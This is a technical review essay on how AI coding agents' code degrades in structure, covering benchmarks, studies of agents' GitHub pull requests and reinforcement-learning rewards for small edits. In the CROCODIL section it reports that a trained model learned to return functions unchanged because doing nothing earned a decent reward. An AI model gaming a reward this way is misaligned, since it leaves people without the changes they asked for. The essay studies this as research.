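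All three models tested at two effort settings had lower erosion and verbosity at the higher setting, while the strict solve rate rose for one model and fell for two. This is some evidence that good structure takes effort, an assumption of the multitask model. Since the strict solve rate did not consistently improve, a reward based on it would give an agent little incentive to make the extra effort. But each row seems to be a single run, and the differences in solve rate amount to three or four checkpoints.

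GPT-6 Astra's verbosity at extra-high effort is below the human average of 0.19, although its erosion is still well above the human level. But verbosity scores depend on the list of patterns used to measure them. GPT-5.5 had a verbosity of 0.27 in an earlier edition of Snorkel AI's page, for what appears to be the same run that now scores 0.32, while its erosion stayed the same. Astra's verbosity can be fairly compared with the human average only if both were measured with the same list.

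### Asking for better structure

In the main experiment, Orlanski and colleagues prompted agents to implement the specification completely and told them that this was all they needed to do. They also tried an "anti-slop" prompt with warnings against functions that do everything, deep nesting, long chains of `if` and `else`, trivial wrappers and needless checks. The table compares the two prompts, with the original prompt's result first in each cell.

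| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Strictly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

The paper is inconsistent about the size of this effect. According to its abstract, such prompts lower initial erosion and verbosity by up to a third, but the text gives the maximum reduction in erosion as 62.3% in one place and 57.6% in another. Based on the averages in the table, the reductions are 34 to 57% for erosion and 27 to 34% for verbosity, so "up to a third" is about right for verbosity but much too low for erosion.

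With this prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote code with less erosion than the average human repository. The finding that agents' code is twice as eroded as people's therefore applies to agents that weren't asked for good structure. This result makes METR's guess that better prompts would fix many code-quality problems more plausible. But the prompt names several of the faults that the two measures detect, so the lower scores partly show that the agents followed instructions.

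A second prompt, with instructions to plan first and refactor at the end, reduced erosion by 14 to 41%. The two prompts raised the cost of a checkpoint by 12% on average.

Orlanski and colleagues emphasise that neither prompt stopped the decline. Quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, although GPT-5.4's code improved from start to finish under the anti-slop prompt. That adds up to about nine points over the seven steps of the longest problems, whereas the prompt lowered erosion by 22 to 28 points. For programs of this length, the better start matters more than the later decline. If the decline continued at the same rate in a project that agents extended for years, it would eventually outweigh the better start.

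The strict solve rate fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points under the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 points under the planning prompt. Most of the decline under the anti-slop prompt came from GPT-5.5, which fell from 29 solved checkpoints to 18. That drop could reflect a real conflict between writing tidy code and passing the tests, like the one SWE-Gate's weaker models showed when given the extra rule. It could also be chance, because there was only one run for each prompt. The planning prompt did slightly raise the core solve rate of all three models.

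### SWE-CI and real project histories

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing projects instead of an empty directory. It uses 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python repositories, with the later version on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead of the earlier one. The agent receives the earlier version and has up to 20 rounds to make it pass the later version's tests.

In every round, an architect agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a programmer agent running the same model changes the code to meet them. The benchmark then runs the tests, and the next round starts from the changed code.

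Let n₀ be the number of tests that the earlier version passes, N the number that the later version passes, and n the number that the agent's code passes after a round. Chen and colleagues define the normalised change a as

a = (n − n₀) / (N − n₀) if n ≥ n₀, and a = (n − n₀) / n₀ otherwise.

Suppose the earlier version passes 60 tests and the later one passes 100. An agent whose code passes 80 tests scores 20/40 = 0.5. If its next change leaves only 45 tests passing, it scores −15/60 = −0.25. The overall result, EvoScore, is a weighted average over the rounds,

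EvoScore = Σ γ^i a_i / Σ γ^i,

where i is the number of the round. With γ above 1, later rounds count for more. If one agent scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three rounds and another scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, both have an EvoScore of 0.6 when γ is 1. When γ is 2, the declining agent gets 0.51 and the improving one gets 0.69.

Chen and colleagues reason that maintainable code is easier to change, so an agent that writes it should do better in later rounds. They therefore infer maintainability from later test results without examining the code. The improving agent in the example may have written code that was easy to extend, or it may just have been slow to fix the easy failures. Models also rank in largely the same order by EvoScore as by the share of tasks they finally solved, so EvoScore may mostly reflect general ability.

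The design also limits the consequences of an agent's early decisions. The maintainers had already settled the project's architecture, the set of tests never changes, and the architect can read the failing ones. An agent therefore works towards a known target, whereas SlopCodeBench's agents don't learn what comes next.

SWE-CI's clearest result is that agents often broke code that had worked. Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression, meaning a test that had passed and later failed. Only two Claude Opus models avoided regressions in more than half of the tasks. The models date from early 2026 or before, and each company's newer models always scored higher than its older ones, so current agents may do better.

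Chen and colleagues also report that regressions become more frequent in later rounds, but this was true of only 12 of the 20 models. If each model were equally likely to show a rise or a fall, at least 12 would show a rise about a quarter of the time. A rise would be expected if the code were getting harder to change, but the researchers suggest that agents solve the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones.

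On solved tasks, all 20 models did worse than the human version on the Maintainability Index, a score that combines traditional measures such as cyclomatic complexity. Fifteen did better than the human version on Pylint, which mostly checks surface conventions such as line length and names. The agents also changed fewer lines than the maintainers did. Chen and colleagues interpret the maintainers' extra lines as investments in abstraction and modular design. Some of those lines may be, but months of project history will also include changes that the chosen tests don't check.

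### Whether measured erosion predicts later failure

None of these results shows that bad structure made the agents fail. Orlanski and colleagues tested this link in an appendix by correlating several properties of a program with the pass rate and cost of the next checkpoint.

| Property of the current program | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
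| Share of duplicated code | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Density of wasteful patterns | −0.052 | 0.151 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion has almost no association with whether the next change works. The researchers tested nine versions of the measure, varying the complexity threshold and the weight given to a function's length. The strongest association was −0.136, from the version that gives length the most weight. The number of lines predicts both failure and cost better than any of the measures of structure.

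The weak correlation between erosion and the cost of the next checkpoint (0.167) could come entirely from program size. Even if only size affected cost, erosion would still correlate with cost as long as larger programs tended to be more eroded. Because size and cost have a correlation of 0.502, a correlation of only 0.33 between erosion and size would produce the observed result.

Size may not be a cause either. Programs are larger at later checkpoints, where tasks are often harder and specifications have more features that can interact, so the number of lines may only indicate how far the agent has got.

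These correlations could also hide a real effect of poor structure. A program that handles more special cases has more branches, which makes it more complex, but it probably also passes more tests. If poor structure also made later changes harder, the two effects could cancel out. Combining different problems and models adds noise. Each problem also ends after at most eight checkpoints, whereas a project's maintainers may have to work around a bad decision for years.

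The prompting experiment is a rough test of whether erosion causes failures, because the prompt changed the structure of the code while the problems stayed the same. If erosion were a major cause, halving it should have produced more successes at later checkpoints. The rate of solving checkpoints in isolation fell from 28.1% to 24.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 26.0% to 23.5% for GPT-5.3-Codex, and rose from 23.5% to 25.5% for GPT-5.4. The prompt may also have distracted the agents, so these results don't rule out a benefit from cleaner code, but a large benefit would probably have raised the rates more clearly.

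There is much better evidence that agents do worse when they build on their own earlier work. In SWE-Milestone, Deng and colleagues gave agents the same tasks with two different starting points. The models scored above 80% when each task started from the human developers' code. When agents had to build on their own earlier work, the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38%. On the scikit-learn tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93% to 21%.

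Most of this drop seems to come from uncorrected bugs. The score for a task combines recall, the share of the required new tests that pass, with precision, which falls with every existing test that breaks. If F is the number of tests fixed and B the number broken,

precision = (F + 1) / (F + B + 1), and score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose an agent makes all 17 new tests of a task pass, but a bug from an earlier task breaks 50 existing ones. Recall is 1, precision is 18/68 = 0.26, and the score is 0.42. The same bug lowers the score of every later task until the agent repairs it. Deng and colleagues found that the agents' recall kept growing almost steadily over a project while precision levelled off, which means the agents could still build new features on their own code but didn't keep the old ones working. They also found that inherited failures made up a growing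 share of Claude Opus 4.6's errors.

Bad structure may have helped cause those bugs. An agent might, for instance, have corrected one of two date parsers but not the other. Deng and colleagues didn't measure structure, so their results can't distinguish bugs of this kind from ordinary mistakes. A training reward that covers a whole series of changes would discourage regressions whatever their cause. But it would favour the helper patch over the copy patch only if duplication made later changes fail, and in SlopCodeBench the correlation between the two is just −0.042.

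A more direct experiment would be to have a skilled developer restructure a program that passes its tests at one checkpoint, without changing its behaviour, and then give both versions to the same agent for the next checkpoint. Both versions would contain the same bugs, so a difference in success could only come from the structure of the code.

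## Agents' pull requests in public repositories

A benchmark gives an agent a fixed task and grades whatever it submits. In public repositories, developers choose which tasks to delegate, may edit the agent's code before anyone else sees it, and can often merge it themselves. Studies of these pull requests show how agents' code fares in use, but they measure the combined work of developers and agents.

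Much of this research uses AIDev, a dataset that records which agent opened each pull request on GitHub. Its curated part has 33,596 pull requests by OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. They date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they provide little evidence about current models. Studies that reuse these pull requests are also not independent of one another.

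### Merge rates

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared the agents' closed pull requests in this dataset with 6,135 human ones. Maintainers merged 76.8% of the agents' pull requests and 82.8% of the human ones. The median change was 90 lines for agents and 88 for humans.

The agents' overall merge rate mostly reflects one product, Codex. By the counts in Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), Codex opened 65% of the agents' pull requests, and developers had merged 83% of those, compared with 51% for the other four agents combined. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) suggests a possible reason for Codex's higher rate. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. That developer may already have read the change and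 thrown away worse attempts.

### Why maintainers reject pull requests

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 717 of the dataset's pull requests by hand, all from repositories with at least 500 stars. They sorted the 353 rejected ones by the evidence the participants left.

| Category | Evidence | Rejected pull requests |
|---|---|---|
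| Agent failure | Failing checks or tests, or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work | 126 (35.7%) |
| Workflow | Duplicate or superseded work, inactivity, trial runs, submission in the wrong place | 110 (31.2%) |
| Unknown | Too little to tell, often because somebody closed the pull request without comment | 117 (33.1%) |

The mix varied by agent. Workflow accounted for 45% of Devin's rejections but only 17% of Codex's.

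None of these categories is about design. If a maintainer rejected the copy patch for the date bug, the rejection wouldn't fit the first category, because the patch works. If the maintainer closed the pull request without explanation, the reason would count as unknown. The 35.7% therefore doesn't estimate how often maintainers reject patches for bad design.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) counted poor design as a separate reason for rejection in 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. Maintainers merged 475 and rejected 92. Poor design accounted for two of the rejections (2.2%) and excess complexity for one (1.1%).

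Maintainers who dislike a design can ask for changes and merge the revised version, or fix it themselves, so such low numbers don't mean that they were happy with the design of the rest. In METR's review, asking for changes was the only alternative to accepting a patch, so its 61% rejection rate counts every request for changes as a rejection, unlike the rejection rates on GitHub. Peralta and colleagues found that reviewers gave feedback or added their own commits in 56 of 364 merged pull requests (15.4%). These interventions commonly dealt with missing tests, the set-up of automatic checks, or the repository's conventions, and less often with core functionality.

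### Merging without review

Most of the merged pull requests in that sample (288 of 364) had no visible feedback and no commits from a reviewer. This was true of 165 of the 167 from Codex. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that, across the whole curated dataset, only 39.7% of agents' pull requests drew a review or comment from any account other than the author's, and 24.2% received a formal review. A merge alone is therefore weak evidence that anybody examined the design, although some developers will have read the code without leaving any record of it.

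Acceptance also depends heavily on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' performance fixes, found that a repository's past rate of merging agents' pull requests predicted acceptance better than any measured property of the fix. Each ten-percentage-point increase in that rate multiplied the odds of acceptance by 1.30, which would raise an even chance to about 57%. In one repository, the owner had already merged seven of the eight other closed agent pull requests, and merged Copilot's fix after 18 minutes without a comment.

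In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), some developers say they approve this code faster because it looks professional, while others say they are more suspicious of it.

### Measuring duplicated logic

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for new functions that do the same job as existing ones. Ordinary clone detectors search for matching text and can miss a function that an agent has written from scratch. Huang and colleagues used the model CodeSage-Large, which turns each function into a list of numbers (a vector) so that functions with similar meaning have vectors pointing in similar directions. They scored a pull request P as follows.

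1. Take every function that was in the repository before the change.
2. Take every function that the pull request adds, leaving out those that it only moves or renames.
3. Compare each new function f with each existing function g by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way.
4. Keep the highest value found anywhere in the pull request:

MRS(P) = max over f of max over g of cos(v(f), v(g)).

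A patch's Max Redundancy Score (MRS) is the highest similarity between any function it adds and an existing one. If the copy patch adds a parser with a similarity of 0.9 to `parse_date` and another function whose closest match is 0.4, it scores 0.9. Huang and colleagues chose the maximum because one badly duplicated function is enough to cause trouble when somebody later corrects only the original.

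In 617 pull requests from a single Python project, crewAI, the score averaged 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people, a ratio of 1.87. Cyclomatic complexity and the amount of added code hardly differed between the two groups in a larger sample of 3,858 Python pull requests.

This is the most direct measurement of duplicated logic in real agent pull requests, but it supports less than the paper's title suggests. Similar functions aren't always duplicates, since two connectors to different databases may look alike for good reason. Taking the maximum also gives higher scores to pull requests that add more functions. The formula is undefined for pull requests that add none, such as the helper patch. If these count as zero, the averages partly measure how often each group adds functions at all. For example, if every pull request with a new function scored 0.6, agents and people would not differ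 in reuse, but the published averages would still result if agents added functions in 48% of their pull requests and people in 26%.

Huang and colleagues studied reviewers' reactions by running an emotion classifier on the comments in the larger sample. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' pull requests scored higher for neutrality, joy and sadness, while comments on humans' pull requests scored higher for anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The researchers conclude that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less watchful and hides the redundancy. But they measured redundancy in one project and emotion across many, and didn't check whether reviewers noticed particular duplicates. A reviewer can point out a duplicate in a neutral comment, such as "Please use `parse_date` here".

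Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, used a program to compare the names in 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests with the code in 2,034 repositories, and found that 6.5% of the comments named something that already existed outside the change. In one, a reviewer told an agent that the project more commonly used `async_evaluate_dataframe`, a function in a file that the agent hadn't touched. Such comments were more common in larger repositories, with odds 1.35 times as high for every tenfold increase in the number of code files. Human pull requests in 1,845 of the same repositories showed a similar trend. In a planned comparison, the trend was slightly stronger for agents, but the difference was just inside the range that Farrag had defined in advance as negligible.

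Farrag suspected that agents might need more of these pointers than people do, because an agent works only from the part of a repository that it is given or finds. The study doesn't establish such a difference, but it can't rule one out, because the program misses many references and reviewers may not notice every function that an agent overlooked. A reviewer may also name an existing file just to explain where new code belongs, so the comments cover more than duplication.

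### How long merged code lasts

Several studies follow code after the merge, on the theory that developers soon have to rewrite bad code. Pham and Ghaleb found that later commits removed 7.33% of the functions and classes that agents had added, compared with 4.10% of those that people had added. Half of the removals of agents' code happened within three days, compared with 34 days for human code. They attribute the difference to agents writing more documentation and tests, which change quickly.

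Kraishan looked for reverts, which undo an earlier change, in the 90 days after each merge. The rate was 6.1% for Codex, 14.5% for Devin and 11.5% for people. The other three agents did not differ significantly from people. The method counts any commit that touches the pull request's most-changed file and has a message describing a revert, so it may include reverts of unrelated work. The agents' and people's pull requests also come partly from different repositories. Only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests come from the 810 repositories that supplied the human ones, while the Codex rate alone is based on 17,756 pull requests.

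*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) compared agents' and people's lines of code within the same repositories, following 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Counting changes of any kind, agents' lines were changing at 1.11 times the rate of human lines at any given time after merging. The 95% interval for this hazard ratio was 0.85 to 1.45, so there was no clear difference. For corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, the hazard ratio was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines.

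For refactoring, which is closer to design, the ratio was 0.75 (0.54 to 1.04), so developers did not restructure agents' code noticeably more often than their own. The extra work looks more like fixing bugs. Xia and Miller also found that agents' lines changed relatively faster in projects that merged more pull requests without review, by about 6% for every extra ten percentage points of pull requests merged unreviewed. That fits with review catching problems, though projects that skip review probably differ in other ways too.

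These results depend on many small decisions about measurement. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tracked 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and analysed them in 88 ways. Code from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually lasted longer than human code. When the researchers treated every line as independent, Devin's code appeared to change sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across repositories. But one commit often changes many lines of a project at once, and allowing for that reduced the number from 15 to three, no more than chance would produce.

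Classifying why a line changed is also error-prone. In an earlier study by the same group, a search for "auth" also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits, which made agents' code appear to need much more preventive maintenance. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's study design to their own data, they too found no significant overall difference, but the result for corrective changes depended on how they classified commits.

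Code survival would be a poor measure of design quality even if it were measured perfectly. If a developer updates the shared helper `parse_date` and overlooks a copy of it, the copy counts as long-lived code and the helper counts as code that needed rework.

### Projects that adopt Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studies whole projects. It compares 806 GitHub repositories that had added a configuration file for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 that had no such file. Most of the 806 added the file between August 2024 and March 2025. The comparison repositories used the same programming languages and had shown similar activity over the preceding months.

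Their method, difference-in-differences, asks how much more the adopters changed than similar projects did over the same period. If complexity rises by 50% in an adopting project and by 20% in its counterparts, the estimated effect is 1.5/1.2, or 25%. In practice, He and colleagues fitted a model to all the months without Cursor,

Ŷ = μ (the repository's usual level) + λ (the month's effect on all repositories) + Γ′Z (size, age, contributors and other activity),

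and used it to predict what each adopter would have looked like without Cursor. The effect is the average gap between the actual and predicted values. SonarQube, a program that analyses source code, supplied the three quality measures.

| Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% |
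| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |

Static-analysis warnings flag possible bugs, security problems and code that is hard to maintain. Cognitive complexity estimates how hard the code is to follow. The gain in lines added came almost entirely in the first two months, but the increases in warnings and complexity lasted.

Larger programs have more warnings and more complexity, so He and colleagues fitted a second model that tracked size, output and quality monthly. In that model, the effect on warnings disappeared and the effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. The paper's discussion also mentions 25%, which matches neither estimate. Most of the deterioration therefore came from the larger amount of code, and a smaller part came from the code being more complex.

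The duplication result is compatible with Huang and colleagues' findings. SonarQube usually needs at least ten matching statements or 100 matching tokens (the small units into which it splits code) to report duplication, so it would miss a duplicate helper that was short or that an agent had reworded. Also, if a project grows while its share of duplicated lines stays constant, its total number of duplicated lines increases.

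He and colleagues also estimated whether complexity slows later work, which SlopCodeBench had not shown for structural erosion. They report that doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines added in the next month by 64.5%, but their coefficient of −0.718 on a logarithmic scale gives a reduction of 1 − 2^−0.718, or 39%. That is still large, but lines added are a crude measure of progress, and interpreting the estimate as causal requires assuming that past complexity affects output only through present complexity.

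Two later studies found similar increases. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), complexity rose by 35% and 43% after adoption of coding agents in two groups of projects that differed in their earlier exposure to AI tools. The group with the 43% rise showed no significant increase in lines added, so the amount of new code may not fully explain the added complexity. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found a rise of 52.7% in projects that had committed little configuration for AI tools, and 26.7% in those with more. The second rise may have been smaller because written guidance helps agents, or because careful teams are more likely to write it.

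### What developers contribute to agents' code

In an earlier study, Rahman and colleagues audited 325 merged pull requests attributed to agents. The agent had made the substantive changes in 67.1% of them, the agent and a person had both done substantive work in 21.8%, and a person had done all the substantive work in 6.2%. Pull requests in the comparison group may also be misattributed, because developers can paste in AI-written code without leaving any sign of it.

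Developers also decide which tasks the agents get. Kraishan notes that agents' good results could come from writing conservative code or from being given small, well-specified jobs, and that the data don't show which. If developers themselves make the changes that require understanding the whole program, agents' code will look better designed than it would on randomly assigned tasks. Agents also work differently here than on benchmarks, because developers can give them project instructions, answer their questions and ask for another attempt. Researchers rarely know which model or prompt produced a change.

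Most of these studies don't select changes that passed a particular set of tests, so their results describe agents' contributions in general rather than test-passing patches. They are even weaker evidence about the effects of training. Codex and Devin differ in their models, instructions, tools and users, and any of these could explain why Devin's revert rate is more than twice as high. Isolating the effect of a test-based reward would require training copies of one model with different rewards and giving them the same tasks.

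## What changes when training rewards more than passing tests

Nobody seems to have published an experiment of that kind on the design of software agents' patches, or even measured the quality of one agent's designs before and after reinforcement learning on tests. The claim that this training makes agents' designs worse is therefore untested. Researchers could test it by comparing DeepSWE-Preview with the model it started from on tasks that both solve, since the two models are public.

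In existing experiments, researchers train small models to edit single functions or files, and mostly measure how much code the models change. Edit size is only one part of design quality, but they can measure it before and after training.

### Training on correctness alone

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, come closest to a before-and-after test. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. In one set of runs, they used GRPO and rewarded only correctness. They call a repair precise if it is correct and changes no more lines than the known fix.

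The table gives percentages before and after this training. The last column divides the precise repairs by the correct ones.

| Language and model size | Correct | Precise | Precise share of correct repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, 3 billion parameters | 53.8 → 80.5 | 33.7 → 34.3 | 63 → 43 |
| Python, 7 billion | 86.3 → 89.8 | 60.7 → 47.4 | 70 → 53 |
| Verilog, 3 billion | 45.9 → 47.9 | 34.1 → 18.6 | 74 → 39 |
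| Verilog, 7 billion | 57.4 → 68.4 | 36.7 → 8.5 | 64 → 12 |

The models solved more tasks after training, but a smaller share of their correct repairs were precise. In the last three rows, precise repairs also became rarer over all tasks, so the models must have stopped making many small repairs that they used to make. The last column might also have fallen because the models could solve the new tasks only by rewriting a lot of code, but that can't explain the drop over all tasks.

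In one example from Ke and colleagues, a function should round 14.5 up to 15 and −14.5 down to −15, but the buggy version swaps the two directions. The model trained only on correctness rewrote the function and got negative halves wrong. The model they trained on both correctness and making small edits fixed the bug by changing two lines.

The drift towards whichever design is already common doesn't explain these results, because most correct repairs were precise before training, so drift should have favoured precise repairs. Something probably made rewriting more successful during training, perhaps that each task described what the whole program should do, which let a model ignore the buggy code and write a new solution. An agent fixing a bug in Django can't do this, so the effect may be much weaker in real repositories.

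The habit also appeared outside the training tasks. After one model was trained only on Python, the share of its Verilog repairs that were correct fell from 57.1% to 48.8%, and the share that were precise fell from 36.4% to 10.9%. This supports the conjecture that rewarding one way of writing code affects how a model handles quite different code.

### Adding a penalty for large edits

Ke and colleagues repeated the training with the same data, number of steps and settings, but added a penalty for large edits. An incorrect repair gets a reward of 0 and a correct one gets 1 − βP. P lies between 0 and 1, and is higher for repairs that change more lines than the other correct attempts at the same task. The penalty applies only when enough attempts at the task are correct.

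With this reward, the larger model's repairs were correct for 91.2% of the Python tasks and precise for 81.6%. On Verilog, the figures were 68.7% and 68.1%. Compared with the correctness-only reward, the share of correct repairs was higher in three of the four settings and 1.5 points lower in the fourth. So the models did not have to make large rewrites to pass the tests.

In the best Python run, β was 0.05, so even the largest correct edit received a reward of at least 0.95. Such a small penalty can matter because GRPO compares attempts at the same task and usually rescales the reward differences within each group. When all the attempts are correct, their rewards differ only by the penalty. A penalty of 0.25 did worse, with 88.8% of repairs correct and 77.9% precise.

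Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, used a simpler formula and a harsher penalty. They put bugs into working Python functions, so they knew the smallest fix for each. If C is the buggy function, G the known fix and M the model's repair, the reward for a repair that passes the tests is

r(M) = 0.1 − e(M), where e(M) = d(M, C) − d(G, C).

Here d is the minimum number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. A failed repair earns −0.2.

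Suppose `parse_date` has 60 tokens and the known fix replaces six of them, so d(G, C) is 6/60, or 0.1. Three repairs that pass the tests all make this fix, but two of them also add checks for unusual input.

| Repair | Tokens changed | New length | d(M, C) | e(M) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fix alone | 6 | 60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| The fix and 15 tokens of checks | 21 | 75 | 0.28 | 0.18 | −0.08 |
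| The fix and 60 tokens of checks | 66 | 120 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.35 |

A reward based only on tests would be the same for all three repairs. Under this formula, the third repair gets a lower reward than one that doesn't work. That makes sense only if the extra checks are useless. Zhu and colleagues could assume they were because they had started from a correct program.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with several versions of the reward and tested it on kinds of bugs that were not in its training data.

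| Reward | Repairs that pass | Average excess edit, e | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |
| Edit size and complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |

Rewarding small edits cut the average excess by almost three quarters. The higher pass rate could be due to chance, since the test had only 400 tasks. The table has no figure for the untrained model on the same test, so it doesn't show whether training on correctness alone made the edits larger.

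The last row shows that adding a design measure to the reward can fail to improve that measure. When the reward included a penalty for cognitive complexity, the model's repairs added more complexity than when the reward was for correctness alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the measure is too coarse for small repairs.

The preference for small edits carried over to real bugs in Java, a language the training didn't include. The model's average excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while its pass rate barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%. With pass rates that low, the result is based on few repairs.

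### When doing nothing pays

A badly balanced penalty can teach a model to avoid necessary changes. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, trained the model Olmo3 7B on changes from pull requests to Rust projects, and multiplied a score for size by a score for test results:

R = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × D_m/D_h) × (0.2b + 0.4p_old + 0.4p_new).

D_m, the size of the model's edit, is (changed characters + 1) × (changed lines + 1). D_h is the same measure for the developer's edit. The term b is 1 if the code compiles and 0 if it doesn't. The other two terms are the share of tests passed for existing behaviour and the share passed for new behaviour.

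A correct edit of the same size as the developer's gets a reward of 1/1.33, or about 0.75. A correct edit that changes twice as many characters and lines as the developer's has a D_m about four times D_h, and gets only 0.43. If the model leaves the function unchanged, the first factor is close to 1. The second factor is 0.6 if the old function still compiles and passes its old tests, so the reward for doing nothing is about 0.6.

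After training, the model's edits were about half as large, and for code written by four of the five models tested it also passed all the tests more often. On Qwen3.5's code, for example, the share of edits that passed rose from 16.9% to 19.1%. But the model returned the function unchanged in about a fifth of cases. Zhong and colleagues note that it had become more willing to do this when it didn't know how to carry out the request, and the arithmetic above shows why that could pay. (In many of these cases the unchanged function didn't compile, so doing nothing earned less.)

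The trained model was particularly likely to miss renames. In one task, a pull request replaced the type `LexError` with `Reject`, and the function needed the same change. The untrained model made the replacement, while the trained one kept the old type and made an unrelated change.

### Learning from human fixes

Reinforcement learning is not the only way to teach smaller edits. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, fine-tuned three models on 1,535 pairs of buggy and fixed programs, and gave extra weight to the code that the fix leaves unchanged. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p_t, the loss is

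L = Σ w_t (−log p_t) / Σ w_t,

where w_t is 2 for tokens that the fixed program shares with the buggy one and 1 for all others. Failing to copy sound code therefore costs the model twice as much as before.

They tested the models on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. Each cell gives the percentage of repairs that passed the tests, followed by the average number of characters changed in passing repairs.

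| Model | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | PAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.7%, 191 | 10.2%, 102 | 13.0%, 69 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 7.9%, 138 | 6.8%, 110 | 10.1%, 79 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5.8%, 143 | 6.1%, 94 | 10.1%, 81 |

PAFT changed two other parts of the training recipe, so not all of the gain comes from the weights. With everything else equal, the weights raised DeepSeek-Coder's pass rate from 8.3% to 10.1% and reduced its edits from 111 characters to 81. A weight of 4 was worse on both measures.

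In one bug, a loop used `break`, which ends the loop, instead of `continue`, which skips to the next item. Without fine-tuning, DeepSeek-Coder rewrote the surrounding logic and failed the tests. After ordinary fine-tuning, it fixed the bug but added an unnecessary check for empty text. After PAFT, it only changed `break` to `continue`.

Models trained to imitate fixes can generalize poorly, though. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on minimal fixes, it repaired 93.2% of programs with familiar kinds of bugs but only 45.8% of those with new kinds. Its score on a general coding benchmark fell by 15 points. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 80.2% on familiar kinds of bugs and 78.2% on new ones, and its general coding score did not fall.

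*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to train models on real issues with reinforcement learning. It avoided running tests during training because setting up thousands of projects to run is expensive. An answer in the wrong format received a reward of −1, and any other answer was scored by its similarity to the human-written reference patch. Python's standard text-matching tool computes that similarity as 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total length of both texts. After this training, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, although it needed 500 attempts at each task and a step that picked the best one.

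This reward distinguishes between some designs that pass the same tests. The helper patch changes the same function as the maintainers' fix and would score well, while the copy patch adds a function in another file and would score badly. A model would also score better by following the maintainers' naming and leaving out anything they left out.

But the reward measures how closely a patch's text matches the reference patch. If the reference has 200 characters and the model's patch differs only in having `<` instead of `>`, the similarity is 2 × 199/400, or 0.995, even if the patch fails every test. A sound fix that shares 60 characters with a reference of the same length scores 0.30. The matplotlib patch that dropped the canvas before saving would probably lose most of its reward. The agent's sympy patch, which avoided the maintainers' faulty extra comma, probably would too, so a model trained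 this way also learns the maintainers' mistakes.

### Where smaller is not better

These experiments show that models can learn to make smaller edits without losing much accuracy. People also seem to find smaller edits easier to review. Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of passing repairs. In 95% of the pairs where a majority preferred one repair, they preferred the one with the smaller edit. Yang and colleagues found similar agreement, but they had told their annotators to prefer patches without unnecessary changes, which makes the result close to circular. Both studies tested whether the measure matches people's preferences, but neither asked maintainers whether they would merge the trained models' patches.

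The training tasks also suit the edit-size reward unusually well. Zhu and colleagues' test functions average about ten lines, and no correct fix changes more than two of them. In a real project, the better design sometimes needs the larger patch, as it did for nushell's error message, where the reward would have favoured the agent's smaller but worse version. Such a reward can also cause new design faults, as the missed rename in the Rust project shows.

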